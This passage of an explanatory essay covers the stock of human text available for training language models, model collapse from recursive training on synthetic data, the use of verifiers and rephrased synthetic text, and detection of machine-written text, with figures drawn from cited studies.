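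Private text is another large reserve. Epoch AI estimates that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold very roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company has access to more than a part. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. If training datasets kept growing at the rates of the early 2020s, a tenfold increase in the stock would last about three years.

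Some AI companies are buying printed books to train on. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk") reported in July 2026 that single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million books, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million different books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. Since the books add so little text, companies presumably buy them for their quality or for knowledge that never reached the web.

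### Languages with less to read

The world total of 300 trillion tokens is divided unevenly among languages. English accounts for nearly half of web content, Spanish for 6%, Japanese for 5% and Chinese for 1.3%, according to figures from the tracking service W3Techs cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). At 1.3% of Epoch AI's 510 trillion tokens, Chinese text would come to under 7 trillion tokens, and filtering would reduce that to perhaps 1.3 trillion.

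The true amount may be considerably larger. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, but another survey put its share of the whole web at around 20% in 2023. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that both Google and Common Crawl may overlook parts of the web outside the West. Much Chinese writing is also on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers.

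The Chinese government treats the shortage as an infrastructure problem. In June 2026, the National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, energy, health care and agriculture. Meanwhile, some publishers are adding terms that forbid AI training on their work.

A shortage of Chinese text has not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on many times more text than the entire Chinese web is estimated to contain, so most of its training data was probably text in other languages, computer code or synthetic data. It still did much better than other leading open models on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. A model can learn chemistry or programming from English text and then discuss it in Chinese. English text helps less with Chinese legal practice, regional speech or local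 history, because often nobody has written an equivalent in English. This gap is likely to be much wider for languages with far fewer speakers than Chinese. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists similar shortages by subject, in medicine, mathematics and high-quality code.

### How much people add each year

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. That is between 6% and 16% of the 3,100 trillion tokens they attribute to the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach. Most of the new text is private, low in quality or both, so comparing this yearly flow with a stock of 300 trillion tokens makes the new supply look more ample than it is.

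The indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Old pages vanish as new ones appear, and between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year. Even 10% growth would add only about 51 trillion tokens a year, of which a fifth, or about 10 trillion, might be good enough for training. DeepSeek used more than three times that amount to train one model.

Paying people to write more would not solve the problem either. Villalobos and colleagues work out that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. (Developers do pay experts for small amounts of specialised material.)

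### What follows if the stock runs out

Training on a text does not use it up. A developer who has trained a model on the whole stock of human writing can train on it again with a better method or a larger model. If developers used the whole stock, each new training set could no longer contain much more human writing than the last, but models would not lose existing abilities for lack of new text.

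New writing would not be enough to restart that growth either, because it adds less than 10% a year to the usable supply, whereas training sets were more than doubling each year. A developer who wanted twice as much data would have to turn to synthetic text, trial and error, video or scientific instruments. Human text would then make up a smaller share of training data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that companies would invest more in such alternatives as text became scarce, and that some of these would succeed, although synthetic data had by then proved reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. If the alternatives failed, progress from pretraining would slow, and developers would have a stronger reason to obtain whatever people had written since the last training run.

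The limit also reflects how inefficiently current models learn. LeCun calculates that a person would need about 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, yet people become competent chemists or lawyers after reading a tiny fraction of that. They also learn from teachers, practice and their senses, so the comparison does not prove that so little text would be enough on its own. But it suggests that a model that learned more efficiently could get much more from the existing stock of writing.

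AI systems could still become more dependent on particular kinds of human writing. Once a model has been trained on most of the available text, another thousand articles on a familiar subject add very little, so the first good account of an unrecorded trade or a poorly documented language is worth more by comparison. News is the extreme case, because older text cannot contain it.

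## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

Developers can use synthetic data when human writing runs short. But a model copies its training text imperfectly, and a second model trained on the first one's output can inherit those errors and add its own. Repeating this process can cause a growing loss of variety and accuracy, called model collapse. Its severity depends mostly on what developers do with the original human text, and partly on which kind of loss a researcher measures.

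### How rare things disappear

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a language, and a learner sees a random sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a learner that only counts words will give it a probability of zero. The learner will never write the word, so later learners who have only that text can't recover it.

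Common words are less likely to be lost when samples are larger. If a word should appear ten times in a sample on average, it will be missing from fewer than one in 20,000 samples. But even a collection of trillions of tokens includes names, facts and turns of phrase that occur only once or twice, and each round of copying could lose some of them.

Measurements lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose a learner fits a bell curve to 100 measurements by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the data most probable. The next learner fits a curve to 100 new measurements drawn from the first curve, and so on. Each learner calculates the variance, a measure of spread, around the average of its own sample. The sample is always a little closer to that average than to the true one, so the estimated variance is, on average, 99% of the true variance. After 100 rounds, about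 37% of the original variance (0.99^100) is left on average.

A standard statistical correction makes each estimate of the variance right on average, but it doesn't stop the variance from shrinking in a typical chain of models. Errors multiply from round to round, so a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves only 75% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical chain has about 36% of its original variance, although the average over many chains stays at 100% because the variance grows very large in a few of them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with samples of a fixed size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction.

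Neural networks can give a sensible probability to a sentence that wasn't in their training data, and so recover some of what a sample missed. They also introduce errors. Some come from limits on what a model can represent, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and others come from the training procedure. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a more flexible model can either reduce the sampling error or reproduce it more faithfully.

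### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a narrower collection of text, a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

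Fine-tuning lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text was not the only difference.

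Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, though it confused its dates. The generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more and more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. They also wrote some passages that it would almost never have produced, so new errors appeared while variety shrank. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, later models did even worse, so repetition was not the cause of the decline.

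Perplexity rose by 28 points but stayed far below the original 115, so the later models were worse but had still learned something about Wikipedia from synthetic text. The researchers generated that text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and this probably sped up the narrowing.

### Keeping the original text

In the harsher version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that AI developers have no reason to do this, since they can keep their old data and add synthetic data to it. They compared the two approaches using small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. OpenAI's models had written these stories, so even the original data was synthetic.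 After each round, the latest model wrote as much text as the original collection contained, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch.

When model-written stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with each round, and by the eighth round the models were producing made-up words. Error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones instead. Adding stories also made the collection larger, so the researchers checked the effect of size by testing a purely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, but more slowly than when stories were replaced.

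Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each round has T examples with d inputs, and random noise with variance σ² affects every answer. If synthetic data replaces the old data, the average error after n rounds is

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × n

If it accumulates, the error is

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

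The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the model's weights 1/i as much. The error depends on the square of that movement, so round i adds 1/i² to the sum. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error. Its middle column approximates the error for a purely synthetic dataset that grows by T examples each round.

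| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | unbounded | unbounded | 1.64 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a large family of standard statistical models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that developers could in theory even discard the original data if each synthetic dataset were sufficiently larger than the last. The datasets would have to grow slightly faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, which is the rate in the middle column, and faster still if the estimates were biased. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) calls such growth prohibitively expensive over many rounds; keeping the original text is much cheaper.

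Accumulation worked better in some settings than in others. In an experiment with a face-generating model, error still rose, though far more slowly than with replacement. The later models kept broad features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. In the regression formula, no later model does better than the first, which was trained only on real data. In this setting, adding unchecked output to an archive protects what the archive already contains but contributes nothing new.

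### Can a little synthetic data stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that appears to contradict this. They report that even if synthetic data makes up only 1% of a training set, larger and larger training sets can stop improving a model. They also study linear regression, but with a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. In the simplest case, the error is approximately

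σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples and p is the synthetic share. The term c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. The first part of the error shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second part remains however large the dataset becomes.

The size of this permanent error depends on the share of synthetic data. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, a value of c² that Dohmatob and colleagues class as very low quality. With 1% synthetic data, the permanent error is 0.0001, and a developer would need 10,000 examples per input before the shrinking part of the error fell to the same level. With 10% synthetic data, the permanent error is 0.01, and the developer would need only 100 examples per input. The formula has no threshold for harm, since any fixed share leaves some permanent error, though a very small share leaves very little. A later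 survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), nevertheless gives the harmful share as 0.1%.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each model's mistakes come from random noise in its training data, so more examples per round would reduce them. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic source is wrong in a consistent way, so collecting more of its output repeats the same mistake. The first group also asks whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while the second asks whether more data keeps reducing it. Both results can hold because error can stop falling without starting to rise.

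The "strong collapse" result also applies to more than AI output. Dohmatob and colleagues count data as synthetic if it follows a different rule from the test data, so an outdated medical textbook written by people would do the same kind of damage. The damage depends on whether anyone corrects or removes the errors. A developer who filters synthetic data is trying to reduce c², the measure of how much the two rules differ.

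Their language-model experiments are weaker evidence than the theory. They trained GPT-2 models, an early type of language model, on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic versions of them. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. The researchers did not observe a complete halt, though they expected one at larger scales. Using a larger model does not reliably protect against the effects of synthetic text. In a test using only synthetic stories, larger models did better than small ones below about 10 billion tokens of training and worse above about 30 billion.

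### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 earlier papers and found eight definitions. In one case, a face generator's error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen at all, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph because error had stopped rising.

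Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which of the eight would be likely under realistic conditions. They assume that developers keep their old data and use more computing power, more text and better filters over time, while the human share of the text falls. The table gives the outlook under those assumptions. They offer no forecast for small rises in error or for invented content, so those two entries are based on the experiments described above.

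| What "collapse" means | Outlook |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
| Error rises at all | Possible |
| Error keeps growing without limit | Unlikely |
| Variety shrinks to almost nothing | Extremely slow with large datasets |
| Extra data helps less than it would have | Possible, by an unknown amount |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | Likely to some extent |
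| Rare cases vanish | Likely to some extent |
| Models produce things unlike any real data | Possible |

The forecast of extremely slow change comes from the chain of counting learners. If each learner sees a sample of the same size, words disappear until only one is left, but the expected number of rounds rises in proportion to the sample size. With samples as large as the web, reaching that point would take trillions of models. Rare words can still disappear in the first round, so the time until only one word is left is a poor guide to how long they last.

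This judgement is persuasive on catastrophic failure, because the most alarming results depend on throwing away the original data. However, two of the four people who made it had also worked on the accumulation study. Their account of normal practice also omits that developers filter the data they accumulate, so each model trains on only part of it. Experiments suggest that error levels off in that case too, but at the time nobody had proved it.

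Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must preserve the original data and also keep getting new text that no language model wrote. Later work supports the first recommendation much better than the second. A company with an archive of human text can prevent runaway error without new human writing, though it still needs new writing for other reasons, such as teaching models about recent events or subjects that the archive barely covers.

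### Chains of learners and their biases

Language evolution researchers have long studied iterated learning, in which each learner is taught with the previous one's output. Griffiths and Kalish showed in a central 2007 proof that such a chain drifts towards whatever its learners expected before they heard anything. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses iterated learning to predict which parts of language a self-trained model should lose first.

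For example, suppose the past tense of "wring" could be either "wrung" or "wringed", and each learner starts out 80% confident that it is the regular form, "wringed". The learner hears one example from a teacher, who uses their own preferred form 90% of the time. The learner then updates that confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, adopts "wringed" with the resulting probability, and teaches the next learner. If the first teacher prefers "wrung", the first learner adopts "wringed" 37% of the time. The figure rises to 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, and settles at 80%. It would also settle at 80% if the first teacher preferred "wringed", so the end point depends only on the learners' initial expectation.

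More examples slow the drift, which helps explain why common verbs stay irregular while rare ones become regular. People showed the same tendency in a laboratory study where each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on a rising straight line, whatever the original relationship.

Human languages have stayed useful because people need to be understood. In experiments by Kirby and colleagues, people learned a language and passed it on in chains. When they only had to learn and repeat it, the language became degenerate. When they also had to communicate, it developed reusable parts with consistent meanings. Guo and colleagues predicted that a language model trained on its own output would at first become more systematic, as regular patterns displaced exceptions. It would later lose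 that structure unless something selected for text that communicates.

### Ten generations of two models

They tested this on two models with about 7 billion weights each, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral's Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, each continuing a short prompt. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these passages, so changes could pass between generations only through the text. They repeated this for ten generations and ran each condition five times.

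One of the three conditions passed all the text on to the next generation, another passed on a random 70%, and the third passed on the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. The scores depended on whether a reader could extract answers from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with one another, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

The main measure was how systematic the text was, meaning how far sentences with similar meanings also had similar structure. Text written by people scored about 0.43. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2.

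| Text kept | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Without selection, structure rose and then fell, as predicted, and random selection made no significant difference. Selection for quality kept the score above its starting level. Mistral behaved in nearly the same way. In a separate test, the models had to work out the meaning of unfamiliar sentences. Without a filter, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%, but with the quality filter it ended at 41%.

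Other losses came in roughly the order that iterated learning predicts. By generation 10, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence structures after almost nine. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the very common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Verbs also became more regular in German and Turkish.

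The early rise could simply be the result of the models cleaning up messy web text. Guo and colleagues tried to rule this out by starting from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. That 0.02 rise is smaller than the 0.04 gap between the highest and lowest ordinary runs at generation 10, so the evidence for the rise is weaker than for the fall. The paper also credits Shumailov and colleagues with an argument about human language transmission that their *Nature* article does not make.

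The result for the quality filter is more convincing, partly because a different scoring model, Google's Flan-T5-XL, gave nearly the same outcome. It fits Henrich's model, in which a group gains skill only if learners can tell who did better. But the filter came from outside the chain. Both scoring models had learned from human text and stayed the same for all ten generations, so they kept supplying a standard that the 7-billion-weight models were losing. The experiment discarded earlier text after each generation, so it does not conflict with the results on accumulation.

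### Social bias

A chain can also exaggerate a social bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 occupations. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. In one version, where each synthetic biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one, the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4.

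Meanwhile perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6. Lower perplexity normally indicates improvement, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, which was becoming easier to predict. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's score dropped from 42% to 32%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before problems show up in ordinary measures. The first round supports this, since the bias gap widened to 15.8 while the MMLU score barely changed, but both got worse after that. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The bias gap rose to 18.8, then returned almost to its starting level, while the MMLU score fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. Growing bias is therefore a risk, but it does not always appear before other measures worsen, and it does not always keep increasing.

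### A fault in the random numbers

Some of the fastest losses of variety may have had causes unrelated to learning from synthetic text itself. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, September 2026) traced one of them to the software that generates the text. A computer produces random numbers from a formula, and a starting number called a seed determines the whole sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiment.

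To choose each token, a program called vLLM draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers. A token that gets a very small number at the 75th position can then be chosen there in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same small number and is chosen even more often.

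Liu and Han tested this with StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. When they used the same random seed throughout, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, and one phrase appeared in every text. With a new seed for each generation, the share ended at about 95%. With a new seed for each text, it stayed above 99%. Six other models also lost variety quickly with a reused seed and kept it with separate seeds.

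At least one published study used a similar setup. In data from its experiment with Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from Google, three-quarters of the texts in one round were passages that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not know how much this affected that study's conclusions, and they did not check which other reports of rapid collapse had the same fault. The fault can't explain the *Nature* result, because that experiment used beam search, which involves no random draws.

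Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three generations of self-training. The other five drifted slowly, much as the theory of sampling error predicts. One of the three, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, was writing jumbled words by the second generation and mostly strings of brackets and punctuation by the third. It still scored as highly diverse on a count of unique phrases, because its texts all differed from one another.

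## Can checked synthetic data replace new human writing?

In most of those experiments, each model trained on whatever the previous one had written. But developers who make synthetic data for a new model usually start from human documents, specify what the generating model should write, and discard at least the worst output.

### How developers make synthetic text

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing human document. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, FAQs, and maths problems with worked solutions. The page supplies most of the facts, and the model changes their form. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text made for the model Trinity Large.

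Synthetic textbooks start from much less human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-weight model write short chapters on those topics, often with exercises. Human writing supplied only the topics, so the facts had to come from what the model had already learned from human text.

Developers also generate training questions from existing questions and texts. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker Nvidia generated questions modelled on the training questions of public tests. It also extracted factual statements from Wikipedia and had one of Alibaba's models turn them into questions. Adding the Wikipedia questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score on a factual test from 40% to 50%.

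Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may need no human text of its own, but the teacher's abilities came largely from human text. Companies also reuse one another's output. About 70% of the training text for *Motif 3* comes from a public Nvidia collection that includes synthetic data.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, combines these methods. The researchers used examples from a leading model to train two smaller models to write questions and reasoned answers. The smaller models then wrote most of a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

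A model trained only on this text knew those articles fairly well. When the researchers asked about 500 of the articles' subjects, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were right. For 600 subjects outside the collection, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its claims were right. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined 7% of the time on those outside subjects, and 81% of its claims were right. Expanding each passage a hundredfold taught the first model very little about subjects outside the collection.

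### What a checker adds

A model cannot learn new facts about the world by sampling from itself. If its weights don't settle whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, a thousand samples will only reproduce that uncertainty. The model can work out consequences of information it already contains, for example by finishing a long calculation, but it can't work out the bridge's date this way. A verifier that rejects a wrong date adds information because it relies on something outside the model.

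Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. About 87% of the kept answers (54 of 62) are right. A checker that passed right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave that figure at 60%, however many answers it discarded.

The gain also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 answers are right, the same checker keeps 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the answers it keeps are wrong. In the original example, a second checker of the same quality would raise the share of right answers from 87% to about 97%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two language models with similar training may well miss the same errors.

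The eight wrong answers that remain are the ones the checker missed. A model trained on them learns to make mistakes that will also pass the next check.

### Many rounds with the same checker

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when models are trained repeatedly on checked synthetic data. Like several of the collapse studies, they used linear regression. The first model estimates the true rule's weights from real data. In each later round, the current model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on those accepted.

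The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, which may be wrong. For an example with inputs x and answer y, it accepts the answer if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the gap between the answer and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r sets how strict the verifier is (smaller is stricter), ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σ_c allows for random noise.

One round of training on checked synthetic data can produce a better model than training on the real data. Filtering removes some of the random error that came from having few real examples, but it adds some of the verifier's bias. The model improves when the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and plenty of accepted examples.

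Over many rounds, the model's estimate moves to θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds its expected squared distance from θ_c is at most ρ^(2k) times the starting value, plus a term for sampling noise. Since ρ is between 0 and 1, the first part shrinks towards zero. The noise term also disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. With a stricter verifier, the estimate still moves to θ_c, but faster.

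For example, suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 7 and the verifier's is 11. As the model's estimate rises from 7 to 11, its error falls from 3 to zero and then rises to 1. The model's estimate would settle at the true value only if the verifier had no bias. If the model had started at 10.5, the same verifier would have doubled its error, from 0.5 to 1.

The researchers saw a similar early gain in a model that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. The final model scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without checking, the images deteriorated badly.

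That is a large improvement from 500 images, but the strong verifier had trained on all 60,000. Information from the other 59,500 reached the model through the verifier's decisions. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with some of them the model got worse.

In a third experiment, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. The verifier was close to ideal because it could compare each summary with a reference summary supplied with the article, and it kept the summaries whose words matched best. Scores rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version made no lasting progress.

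### How much synthetic text is too much?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens of different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. They tested how well each model predicted human text it hadn't seen. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached a given accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse.

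The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. For textbooks it was often below 5% in small training runs, though it rose with scale. The web pages in this comparison were unfiltered, so some of the advantage may have come from the generating model cleaning up bad pages. The researchers also did little filtering of the synthetic text, so the gains did not depend on anyone checking individual claims.

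Niklaus and colleagues found that a higher share worked best. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave an average score of 13.8.

| Format of the synthetic text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
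| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Common questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding human text helped in every case, though hardly at all for maths problems. When the researchers varied the share of synthetic text, scores peaked at 60% to 80%, at least twice the share Kang and colleagues recommend. Differences between the tests may explain much of this gap. Training on ordinary web prose helps a model predict such prose, whereas a page rewritten as questions and answers resembles an exam. The synthetic formats did worse than web text on tests of common sense.

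Using a larger generating model brought little benefit beyond about 8 billion weights in one of these studies and 1 billion in the other. Most of the value therefore probably comes from the human document and the new format. If it came mainly from the generator's own knowledge, a model with 70 billion weights should have produced better training text than one with 8 billion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared original web pages with questions and answers made from the same pages, and the average test scores were almost identical, at 0.440 and 0.441.

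A third study looks much less favourable to synthetic data. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion weights and reported little change when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic. At 30%, the smallest model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 8.2% to 5.1%, a relative loss of 38%. The largest model's accuracy fell from 28.6% to 24.1%, a relative loss of 16%.

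These results come from fine-tuning models on their own answers with all filtering deliberately switched off. That probably explains why a 30% share of synthetic data did harm here when a similar share helped Kang and colleagues, whose rephrased text stayed close to human documents. The exact thresholds also deserve caution. The paper gives two different accuracies, 19.3% and 23.8%, for what appears to be the same test of the same model. Its formula for a safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the text gives 27%.

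*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests most directly whether synthetic text can replace more human text. The researchers trained a generator to rewrite a small collection of human text, rewarding versions that kept the original meaning. For a model with 400 million weights, the rewritten text made the collection worth 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating it did. This recovered 79% of the benefit of having the full human collection. The method still worked when the generator was a version of the small model itself. Rewriting can evidently replace a good deal of additional text of the same kind, at least for small models, but it can't supply facts that appear only in documents left out of the small collection.

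### What recent models use

Some developers now use synthetic text for nearly half of their pretraining data. Sirovatka and colleagues report more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens in a 20-trillion-token collection, or about 40%. For the smaller models in *K2-Horizon*, the share is about 45%. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports only a combined share for filtered and synthetic web text, which is 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes repeating synthetic text several times while leaving out large pools of medium-quality web pages.

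Not all of this text is checked for accuracy. The K2-Horizon developers removed cut-off passages and endless loops but kept worked solutions that contained mistakes. They argue that at trillions of tokens, repetitive synthetic text is a bigger danger than errors, and that discarding everything with an error would make the text more repetitive.

Niklaus and colleagues have some evidence for this view. They examined 1,000 maths problems each from SmolLM2 and one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's model always included a complete solution, while SmolLM2 did so only 68% of the time, yet training on SmolLM2's output gave better results. Alibaba's model opened 115 of its texts with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A strict checker could therefore make a training set worse by favouring one safe pattern, even if every statement it let through was true.

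### Finding machine text that nobody labelled

Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to, because web pages written by models are rarely labeled. Most detectors rely on machine text being unusually easy for language models to predict. DetectGPT makes small edits to a passage and measures how its probability changes. Binoculars compares the scores of two closely related models. Watermarking instead hides a statistical pattern in the text as a model writes it, so it works only if whoever runs the model cooperates.

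*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to screen whole collections of text before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models differ in the probability they assign to each text. Machine text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases, and smaller differences between the three models' probabilities. The program then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of writing from before text generators were widely used.

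In tests with four small generators, the program rated a machine text as more suspicious than a human one in 81% to 97% of comparisons. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and none came from a leading model. With a simple threshold, the program wrongly flagged up to 21% of clean text, against a target of 5%. A threshold set on a separate sample cut this to between 4% and 7%, but most of the "clean" text in that test came from templates.

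When most of a collection is human writing, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that much of the text a detector flags is human. If 10% of the collection is machine text, and a detector catches 80% of that but wrongly flags 5% of the human writing, then 36% of the flagged text is human. Detectors are therefore better for estimating how much machine text a collection contains than for removing it cleanly. A developer may not want to remove all of it, since a model's correct explanation can be more useful than a person's confused one.

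### Where the checker gets its knowledge

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for producing synthetic data. The software can check output with fixed rules, outside services or language models acting as judges, and people inspect a small sample before the full run. A fixed rule can confirm that a table has the right columns, but deciding whether an explanation of a tax law is accurate takes knowledge, and a judge model learned most of its knowledge from human text.

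A small group of people can also guide the checking of far more text than they could write or read. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that translates English documents into twelve Indian languages. Each translation has to pass an automatic quality check, and people review samples to improve the instructions and the checks.

Such a checker reduces the need for new human writing on subjects its training data covers, and it can keep working long after its training ends. But it has no sound basis for approving a true report of last week's election, or a discovery that contradicts the textbooks it was trained on. If the result of Yi and colleagues carries over to language models, a model trained against the checker for long enough would also pick up its errors. The dependence on people would then have moved from the training text to the checker, which the developer would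 have to keep up to date. The developer could do that with human sources, or instead use a checker that tests claims directly, as a proof checker does for mathematics and a laboratory instrument does for some claims about nature.

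## How far can AI learn by trial and error instead of from human examples?

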